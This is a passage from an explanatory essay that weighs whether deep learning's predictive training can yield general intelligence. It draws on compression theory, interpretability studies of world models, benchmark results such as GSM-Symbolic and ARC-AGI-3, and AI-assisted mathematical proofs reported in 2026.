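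Not everyone thinks efficiency is essential to intelligence. *tufazip* (He, 2026) compares Chollet's definition with an older one by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for whom an agent is more intelligent the better it reaches its goals across many different settings. A system that gains broad ability from enormous amounts of data is highly intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition but less so by Chollet's, and further experiments on the system would not resolve the disagreement.

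### The argument from training

The five charges are about what AI systems do. There is also a general argument that systems built by deep learning could not do otherwise:

1. Developers train these systems to predict.
2. Training a system to predict gives it only surface regularities, such as which words tend to follow which.
3. General intelligence needs more than surface regularities.

If all three claims are true, more data and more computing power will produce better pattern recognition but never general intelligence.

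The claim that developers train the systems to predict is accurate for pretraining but leaves out reinforcement learning, where the model writes an attempt $y$ of its own and a checker gives it a reward $r$. Each step depends on how far the reward exceeds the average $b$ for that problem:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(r-b)\,\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial w}$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem, and one earns a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The average reward is ⅛, so the update makes the successful attempt more probable, with a multiplier of ⅞, and each failed attempt less probable, with a multiplier of −⅛.

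Rewarding models for success, rather than training them only to imitate, weakens the argument, but perhaps not by much, because a model can be rewarded only for what it already produces at least occasionally. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and found that the pretrained models eventually solved more problems than the versions refined by reinforcement learning. The refined models needed fewer attempts, which suggests that the extra training made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) trained for much longer and did find problems that only the refined model could solve. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes a view similar to Yue's, that pretraining supplies the knowledge and later training lets the model access it. Most of the dispute is therefore about what a model can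 learn from prediction.

### Prediction as compression

The main argument that prediction can teach more than surface regularities comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Shannon showed that a good predictor can serve as a good compressor. If a predictor gives probability $p$ to the symbol that comes next, an efficient code can store that symbol in about

$$-\log_2 p \;\text{ bits}$$

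A symbol with a probability of one half takes one bit to encode, while one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. The decoder runs the same predictor as the encoder, so the compressed file only has to record how the text departs from the predictions. In 1951 Shannon had people guess a passage letter by letter, and estimated from their guesses that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would carry 4.75 bits. Greene (2026) points out in *Compression and Intelligence* that the pretraining loss is the average number of bits needed per symbol (up to a choice of units), so pretraining directly optimises compression.

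Training a model to predict text might lead it to learn more than surface statistics. Suppose a file contains a thousand sums such as 417 + 268 = 685, each with a three-digit answer. A predictor that uses only digit frequencies gives each digit of an answer a probability of about 0.1. Encoding the answers then takes 3.3 bits per digit, or about 10,000 bits in total. A predictor that can add might give each correct digit a probability of 0.99, which reduces this to 0.0145 bits per digit, or fewer than 50 bits in total.

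A predictor could achieve the same result by memorising every possible sum, but there are 320,400 of them, and storing the answers would take roughly three million bits. The rule for adding digits and carrying takes far less space. So a network with limited room and varied data does better by representing addition, the process that produced the text. Supporters extend this reasoning to everything people write about. To predict the last line of a detective story that names the murderer, it helps to have worked out who did it. The Decoder reports a version that Ilya Sutskever dates to 2016, in which a good compressor given two datasets together finds and uses whatever structure they share.

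Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, bases a general account of AI on this idea. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the field's many techniques mostly make use of the intelligence that comes from one simple process, "training a compressor" on a very large body of data. He therefore proposes pretraining loss as a common measure for comparing developers' models. OpenAI measures the loss on held-out data from its own code, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). In Pachocki's account, working through intermediate steps began to help at a loss of about 0.91, GPT-4's level, and losses below 0.8 brought "transformative capabilities in fields like cybersecurity and mathematics" (quoted in Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*).

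Pachocki accepts much of the sceptics' description of the method. He agrees that most of the progress comes from one simple process, training a predictor, but he thinks this process produces intelligence. He and the sceptics disagree about what a good enough predictor must contain.

Pachocki's statement that compressors and predictors are equivalent is slightly broader than what has been proved. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Pass, 2026) proves that next-token predictors are equivalent to compressors whose outputs sort in the same order as their inputs. Anyone who has one can build the other with almost no loss. The equivalence fails for compressors in general if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as nearly all cryptographers believe. In that case, not every good compressor contains a usable predictor, but this hardly affects language models, which are already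 predictors.

Good compression does not guarantee broad ability either. The program tufazip, by He, uses a small transformer to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia into 105 million, including the decoder, or 0.84 bits per byte. It took second place in a compression contest that has run for more than twenty years. The transformer has 163 million parameters and keeps learning as it works through the file, so much of its success comes from adapting to that one file, and nobody would expect it to prove theorems. Pachocki's argument is about compressing new text from a vast range of sources, which is much harder to do with tricks that suit a single file.

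A model can be capable without having a low loss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives the joke example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives some real text a probability of zero, but it could be arbitrarily capable. Ivanov also compared 19 open-weight reasoning models and estimated that, at a fixed pretraining loss, their scores on Epoch AI's general scale still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the pace of the best open-weight reasoning models. So even if prediction supplies the foundation, much of the recent improvement comes from what developers do after pretraining. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same objection to loss as a measure in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), and adds that companies' figures are hard to compare because models differ in their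 data and in how they split text into tokens.

The compression argument shows that representing the source of the data would reduce the loss, but not that gradient descent finds that representation. A collection of rules of thumb might predict almost as well and be easier to reach by small steps. Researchers can only find out which happens by examining trained networks.

### Evidence from inside models

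Researchers who look for such representations call them *world models*. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), the field has converged on a working definition of a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. If the data are lists of chess moves, the hidden state is the position on the board.

The best-known early evidence came from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves, without telling it about the board or the rules, and it learned to predict legal moves. They then trained a second, small network, called a *probe*, which could read the contents of each square from the transformer's internal activity. A probe might pick up information that the transformer never uses, so they also altered the internal activity to change the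 contents of a square. The transformer's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board, which shows that the representation helped to cause the predictions. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues found a simpler code. The network recorded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, and adding or subtracting a fixed list of numbers was enough to change its record of a square.

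Nanda and another group of colleagues (2023) also worked out almost completely how a small transformer does addition on a "clock" with 113 hours, where the numbers wrap round after 112. They trained it on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those pairs and failed on the rest, but after much more training it began to answer the unseen pairs correctly too. Inside, the researchers found that the network turned each number into an angle, as if moving a hand round the clock, and scored every candidate answer $c$ to the sum of $a$ and $b$ by

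$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

for a handful of whole numbers $k$. The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer. The training data contained only sums and answers, so the network had found this method for itself. The experiment also shows that memorisation and a general method can develop one after the other in the same network, and that performance on the training data does not distinguish them.

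These networks were tiny and each did one job. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model of the time. Their method, *circuit tracing*, replaces part of the model's calculation with a much larger set of units called *features*, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing. The researchers trace which features influence which others on a given prompt, then check the explanation by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

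Researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active first and then helped to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". It had therefore combined two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, rather than just recalling a sentence linking Dallas to Austin. When the model wrote rhyming verse, features for possible rhyme words became active before it began the line, and changing those features changed how the whole line led up to its ending.

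Arithmetic gave a more mixed result, involving both lookup and calculation. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the answer and another to find its last digit from a memorised fact about numbers ending in 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. But when asked how it had found the answer, the model described carrying the one, an explanation that came from human text about arithmetic instead of from what the network had done. Lindsey's team got a satisfying account from their method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so their examples show what the model can do but not how often it works this way.

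The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. It did so almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 on new systems, where 1 is a perfect fit. Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses, but it was Newton who found the law of force behind them:

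$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. To find out whether the network had made the same step, the researchers trained it a little further, to predict the forces on the planets. A network that already represented masses and distances should have learned this easily. Its predictions were poor, and when the researchers searched for a formula to describe them, they got a different piece of nonsense for each of five sets of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance at all. A comparison model with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

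Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. If two different lists of moves lead to the same board, a network that reasons from the board should treat them alike when it learns a new task, and it should usually treat different boards differently. The networks they trained did poorly on this test, although their top prediction was a legal move at least about 90% of the time. Networks trained further to reconstruct the board often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal next moves as the real one. They seemed to have kept only as much information about the board as they needed to predict the next move.

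This does not contradict Li's result. A network can carry information about the board, and even use it to choose a move, without relying on that information when learning something new. But that reliance matters a great deal for general intelligence, since the point of understanding a mechanism is to help with new questions. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes a similar failure with city streets, where models that predicted the next step almost perfectly produced impossible routes and failed after small disturbances.

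Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed the failure on orbits largely to how Vafa's team had set up the problem. The transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. It had to learn the layout of space from scratch, and did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

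The new network still did not find Newton's law while it could see 100 past positions. Probes could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998), but could read the forces less well (about 0.9). When the researchers let it see only the last two positions, the result reversed, and probes recovered the forces with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. The reason is in the physics. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give the next position from the last two and the pull of the sun:

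$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{\lvert \vec r_t\rvert^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

A network cannot determine an ellipse from two positions unless it also represents gravity. With a hundred positions, it can fit the ellipse and continue the curve, and its forecasts were in fact more accurate.

The same kind of network can learn either Kepler's description or something close to Newton's, depending on what helps it predict. An ellipse is more than a surface regularity, since no single position contains it. But the ellipse-fitting network predicted better, so better prediction did not lead to the deeper law here. A system facing an unknown law would also lack the help that researchers provided in these cases. Liu and colleagues chose their restriction because they already knew Newton's laws, and the researchers who used probes looked for forces because they knew that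 forces mattered.

These results show that a system trained to predict can learn more than surface regularities, but that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee an understanding of the mechanism. What a network learns depends on its data, its design and how much the deeper structure improves its predictions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) suggests that sufficiently diverse data may lead a language model to learn many partial models of actions and their consequences, and that explicit training on records of actions can improve them. Vafa's network lacked such diversity because it was trained only on orbits, so its failure is limited evidence about models whose training data includes physics textbooks. Even where researchers do find world models, they remain uncertain why those models formed. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid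 Walkers* (2026) lists examples from chess, geography and time, and notes that the tasks are too complex to say exactly which regularities in the data produced the representations.

### Expertise and the cost of learning

The remaining claim is that general intelligence needs more than recognising patterns. Hubert Dreyfus's account of skill casts some doubt on this, as does an experiment by William Chase and Herbert Simon. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), they showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 of some 25 pieces correctly, a good amateur about 8 and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the others. The master's advantage came from recognising familiar groups of pieces, not from a better memory in general. If so much of an expert's ability is recognition, calling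 a machine a pattern recogniser does not put it in a different category from the expert.

But chess masters also calculate, and they have to think through unfamiliar positions. A stronger reply is that people learn their patterns from far less experience. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, played 44 million games against itself to learn chess. A person who played ten games a day for twenty years would play 73,000. In language, a child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words by the age of about 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much. By Chollet's definition, a gap this large counts heavily against the machine's intelligence, even where the resulting skill is equal.

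Defenders of deep learning answer that the comparison ignores what evolution has built into people. Chollet's formula does count inherited knowledge, as priors, but the human genome can't hold enough of it to close the gap. Its roughly three billion letters, at two bits each, come to less than a gigabyte, and most of them have nothing to do with the brain. The text used to train Llama 3 would fill tens of thousands of gigabytes. LeCun argues instead that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. This visual data may explain how children learn about objects and space, but it explains less about language and abstract thought, since children born blind acquire both.

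A better defence is to compare a trained language model with an adult rather than a newborn. The model can often pick up a new task from a handful of examples in its prompt, just as an adult draws on years of earlier learning to learn a new card game in an evening. This makes the gap much smaller for tasks related to what the model has already learned. But the adult still remembers the game next week, whereas the conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so the model needs the examples again unless someone has stored them.

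## How AI systems do on unfamiliar problems

One way to test whether a system can do more than recall its training data is to give it a problem that the data could not have contained. This is difficult because developers train language models on much of the public internet, including many of the tests used to judge them.

### Keeping the answers out of the training data

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Developers search for copies and delete them, but text matching misses paraphrases, translations and forum posts that discuss the solution. To measure the effect, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI (2024) wrote about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K, a public set of school maths questions. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models scored about the same on both sets.

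OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed a larger gap. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software through its flaws, but only 39% on a version built from cases from June to August 2026, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Contamination may explain part of the difference, but the newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit.

Changing the names and numbers in an old test will expose a system that memorised the answers, but not one that memorised the method. A tester can also measure learning during the test, for instance by giving the system an unfamiliar game and tracking how much it improves with practice. Leaked information about the test distorts this measure less, because the tester compares the system's later attempts with its earlier ones.

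Even when a test is kept hidden, developers can generate thousands of practice problems that resemble the ones in it. The training data then includes many similar problems but none of the actual test questions, and people disagree about whether a high score still counts as generalisation.

### School maths with the details changed

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of the GSM8K questions into templates, so that a question about Sophie's 31 toys could be asked with other names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each question and tested more than 20 models on them. Most models did worse than on the original questions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The strongest models lost little, with GPT-4o's score falling by 0.3 points.

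Each model's score also varied from one set of 100 questions to the next, which Mirzadeh's team took as a sign of fragile reasoning. Some variation is inevitable, however. If a model answers a share $p$ of questions correctly, chance alone can spread its scores on sets of $n$ questions with a standard deviation of up to

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model that gets 80% of 100 questions right, the standard error is 4 percentage points. Desi Ivanova and colleagues concluded in 2025 that chance could account for much of the reported variation.

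In their other experiment, which is harder to dismiss, the researchers added a remark to each question that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185. With such remarks added, GPT-4o's score fell from about 95% to 63%, and the score of Phi-3-mini, a small model, fell by 66 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data, where nearly every number in a school maths question matters. They did not test the altered questions on people, who might also assume that a teacher mentions the small kiwis for a reason.

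o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, lost about 17 points in the same experiment, roughly half as much as GPT-4o. Working through intermediate steps therefore reduced the weakness without removing it.

### Puzzles that get longer

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), from the same group at Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made harder one step at a time. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n-1$ moves, which is 127 for seven disks and 1,023 for ten.

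On the easiest puzzles, ordinary language models did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and both kinds scored zero at high difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every time once the Tower of Hanoi puzzle reached ten disks. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt hardly helped.

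Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Another of the puzzles, in which pairs of people have to cross a river under certain restrictions, has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Apple's researchers had counted the models' failures on these cases as errors. The longest Hanoi solutions would also have exceeded the models' output limits. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves, several models wrote a correct one for 15 disks.

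Output limits cannot explain the failures at eight or ten disks, where the list of moves would have fitted. Small slips may explain many of them. If a model makes each move correctly with probability 0.999, it completes all 1,023 moves with probability

$$0.999^{1023} \approx 0.36$$

If the probability of getting each move right is 0.99, the chance of a perfect solution falls to about 1 in 29,000. The score can therefore drop suddenly even if ability doesn't, and a person writing out a thousand moves by hand would probably make a mistake too. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments in 2025, and their results supported each side in part. Models still struggled at around eight disks, even when asked for only a few moves at a time, but they easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs once the researchers left out the impossible cases.

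Later that year Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model with no special training in reasoning, to complete a 20-disk tower without an error in more than a million moves. They gave it the procedure, asked for one move at a time and took a vote among repeated answers. *The Illusion of Thinking* is therefore good evidence that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures on their own. But those models could write the procedure as a program, so the paper is weak evidence that they did not understand it.

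### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet designed the ARC tests around a definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In the first version, ARC-AGI-1 (2019), each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle has a different rule. One might be to fill every closed green outline with yellow. The solver then has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right.

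Two people who tried the original hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the annual competition built around the tests. GPT-3 scored zero, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. The top competition score rose from 33% to 55.5% that year (ARC Prize, 2024). That December, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5% at roughly $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher at about $12 per puzzle, although much of the saving came from running fewer attempts in parallel.

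The ARC results also show that little of the test depends on general knowledge. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on only ARC puzzles, including the example pairs of the puzzles it had to solve. The model beat many large language models on the first version of the test but scored only 7% on the second.

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, combine several rules or make a rule depend on context. The human score is often given as 100% because at least two members of the public solved each puzzle, but panels of testers averaged about 60%, TechCrunch reported at the launch. The best AI systems then scored in single digits. The 2025 competition winner reached 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. By late December, the startup Poetiq had scored 75% on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2, for under $8 each, according to The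 Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

Chollet thought much of this progress came from targeted training. In an article reposted on a forum (wjfox and funkervogt, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*), he estimated that OpenAI had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2025 training models on puzzles generated from the public examples. He called this "preemptive brute forcing", an attempt to guess every possible task in advance.

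ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, makes guessing in advance harder. It puts the system into small turn-based games without stating the rules or the goal. The system has to act, see what changes, work out what counts as winning and then plan how to win. The launch rules scored each level by comparing the number of actions the system took, $a$, with a human benchmark, $h$:

$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

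up to a fixed maximum. A system that finished a level in ten times as many actions as the benchmark earned only 1%, so a score near zero does not mean that the system finished nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro led at the launch with 0.37%, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. The next generation of models also stayed below 1%, and an analysis of 160 games, described in The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, found that they kept making the same kinds of mistake.

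In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, although it had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about networks. OpenAI's engineers suspected the test setup, so they let the model keep its private reasoning between moves and summarise long games instead of losing the early part. Its score tripled (OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026)), and it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had solved any level beyond the first.

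The setup mattered even more for GPT-6 Astra in September. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A second setup, the *provider adapter*, also preserves its hidden reasoning. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The whole test cost about $26,000 in the standard setup and about $19,000 with the adapter. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". For comparison, ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted.

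Newer models show the same gap, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports:

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with 81.2%. The adapter allows a fairer comparison with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a move ago. The standard setup partly measures how well a model takes notes, which is a different skill.

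The best scores on ARC Prize's results page for the older versions of the test are 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Systems much smaller than the leading commercial models have also improved. The winner of the 2026 competition, which requires entries to run offline on limited hardware, scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competing system, built on an open Chinese model, that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with a single graphics processor and nine hours of running time, without training on the test games. The system's agents test guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of actions and keep files of which guesses they have confirmed or ruled out.

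Astra similarly described each game in its own shorthand, which recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which actions had to come next. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines learned to finish the games.

Chollet's view of language models has changed accordingly. In 2024 he argued that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the field into language models, a remark quoted in Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (2026). In December 2025 ARC Prize (2025) ranked reasoning systems alongside the invention of language models, but still thought AGI needed new ideas. After Astra's result, Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his AGI forecast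 earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). ARC Prize does not regard Astra as AGI, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite endings.

Melanie Mitchell's view has shifted less. In 2023 Mitchell and colleagues gave GPT-4 simple ARC-style puzzles grouped by concept, such as "inside" or "above". GPT-4 solved 33% of them, compared with 91% for people. By 2025 the best reasoning models matched people on these puzzles when they received the grids as text. But when Mitchell's group asked the models to state the rules they had used, those rules captured the intended concept much less often than people's did. A model might, for example, rely on the numbers that encode the colours. In March 2026 Mitchell still doubted that language models had the kind of world models needed "to make sense of the world and deal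 with novelty" (Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*). By August, according to Quanta Magazine, Mitchell was describing AI as an "alien intelligence" and recommending the methods that psychologists use on babies and animals. ARC-AGI-3 partly addresses the concern about unintended rules, since a player who relies on an accidental feature of one level will usually fail on the next.

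### Learning a board game

An ARC game is short, and the system starts afresh with each one. Epoch AI tested whether models improve at a complicated task over many attempts, using Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. The player builds a deck of cards and pursues 21 objectives. An experienced player takes two to four hours to play through the part Epoch uses.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) describes the first results. Models played 10 or 30 times, could take notes and knew that only the last fifth of their games would count. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored about the same at the end as at the beginning, far below an expert's 20 objectives. Their main weakness was in managing "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck is empty. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8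 each lost 2.1 cards a round to fatigue, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. The models also tried few of the possible decks, although most of their games did not count. A written strategy guide raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

An outside auditor thought Epoch's setup made learning harder than necessary, for instance by not warning models before their records of earlier play were condensed. Epoch kept that feature but added a better measure. It now compares a model's best score in two games played after eight practice games with its best score when it plays only two games in all. In July, the gain from practice was zero or negative. By October, it was two to three objectives for several leading models and five for Claude Opus 5.5 in one version of the experiment, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. The best models now score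 above the median of 13 human players and occasionally match the top one. Epoch recruited these players through its own contacts, so they may not be typical.

GPT-6 Astra made the largest jump by discovering that one card let it avoid most of the game's difficulties, and it got a perfect score in over half its attempts (Epoch AI). The best human player had used the same card. Epoch then banned the card because it wanted to measure general skill at the game, not the discovery of a single trick. But finding a trick that earlier models missed even when they used the card is also a kind of learning.

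The July conclusion that AI does not get better with practice was out of date within three months. The improvement is still modest, and it depends on written notes. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) points out that Astra discards its shorthand notes after each ARC game, so nothing builds up from one task to the next.

### Proofs that nobody had written

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a near-perfect score for Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research mathematics. The score is open to some doubt because OpenAI paid for the test and has access to many of its problems. Open problems don't raise this doubt, since they have no answers to leak, and AI systems settled several famous ones in the last months of 2026.

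In September OpenAI produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves when an outside force acts on it. The best-known question about these equations is whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow can become infinite at some point. People had already stated the problem precisely, and Faisal reports that ARC Prize's organisers cite the proof as an example of AI working exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them.

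OpenAI's models proved the *local smoothing conjecture* on 18 October. Christopher Sogge had proposed it in 1991 as a limit on how sharply waves can focus, averaged over a period of time. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture says roughly that a set containing a needle pointing in every direction cannot be too thin, even if its volume is zero. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. A version of the new proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, was ready the next day. OpenAI published both versions in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

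The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November involved the most human work. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. Apart from a simple series that mathematicians already understood, all of these points lie on one line in the complex plane. It follows that the number of primes up to $x$, written $\pi(x)$, stays close to a smooth estimate:

$$\left|\,\pi(x)-\int_2^x \frac{dt}{\ln t}\,\right| \le C\sqrt{x}\,\ln x$$

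for some constant $C$. The mathematician Levent Alpöge guided Claude for months, and a proof-checking program verified the argument with the help of a large library of formal mathematics.

In December an internal Anthropic model settled the *invariant subspace problem*. In a complex space with two or more (but finitely many) dimensions, every linear transformation maps at least one line through the origin into itself. The problem is whether every bounded linear transformation on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space similarly maps some closed subspace, other than the zero point and the whole space, into itself. The model constructed a transformation that does not. Anthropic's researchers confirmed its five-page argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

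These proofs show that AI systems do more than recall stored cases. They are also strong evidence against the looser claim that the systems only blend nearby examples, because generations of experts had the same published examples and had not found the proofs. That claim could still be true, since a proof can combine known techniques in a new way, and nobody withheld a whole branch of mathematics from the training data. But if "blending" includes combinations that the best human mathematicians missed, the claim is not much of a criticism.

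ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence than the proofs on Judea Pearl's complaint that deep learning captures associations and not causes, because pure mathematics involves no interventions in the world. A player of the ARC-AGI-3 games has to find out what each action does by trying it, and Astra used what it found to plan. But the games test causal reasoning only in small worlds with fixed rules. Neither the proofs nor the games settle whether the systems understand meaning in Emily Bender's sense, which depends on a speaker's intentions.

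Astra's results are mixed on Chollet's measure. It learned the ARC games in fewer actions than most people needed, but it had far more prior training than they did.

### Work without an automatic check

The sceptics' best reply is that these successes come from problems where a computer can check the result, for example by verifying a proof or counting the moves in a game. Developers can then reward a model for millions of correct attempts in training, and the model can try many approaches and keep the one that works. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra builds symbolic models of its surroundings, as he had long said AI should. But he expected Astra to do best where answers can be verified, and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

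Some evidence supports him. R&D World describes an experiment in which AI agents worked as independent researchers for six days with budgets of $3,000. They reviewed the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers. But they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments, and their papers were rated "reject" and "strong reject". 虎嗅网 reports that an AI system running a San Francisco shop on its own lost $62,000 in the shop's first four months, after falling behind on the rent and approving staff leave indiscriminately.

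The shop does not fit the explanation perfectly, because anyone can check whether it made a profit. But its feedback was slow, and it was hard to tell which decision had caused a loss, so fast and specific feedback may matter more than whether a computer can do the checking. The local smoothing proof also suggests a limit to the explanation. The formal version came a day after the proof, so the models apparently found the proof before a checker had confirmed it, although checkers may well have helped to train them.

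Models have also improved at work that only people can judge. In 2025 OpenAI collected tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, from professionals in 44 occupations. It had other professionals compare the models' work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. They rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of cases in September, and GPT-5.2's in 70.9% in December. OpenAI ran the comparison, which included its own models, and the tasks came with full instructions, so the models did not have to decide what was worth doing.

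This suggests a narrower version of the sceptics' claim than the one about automatic checks. Models do well when someone has defined the task, even if only a person can judge the result, and less well when they have to choose the goal or notice over weeks that a plan is failing. ARC Prize is designing ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, partly to test this weakness. Its tasks will require systems to invent new ideas as well as apply known ones.

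## Whether deep learning is the only major advance in two decades

The leading systems in these tests are all neural networks trained by backpropagation, as AlexNet was in 2012. Someone could therefore accept all the results and still think that AI has had only one big idea.

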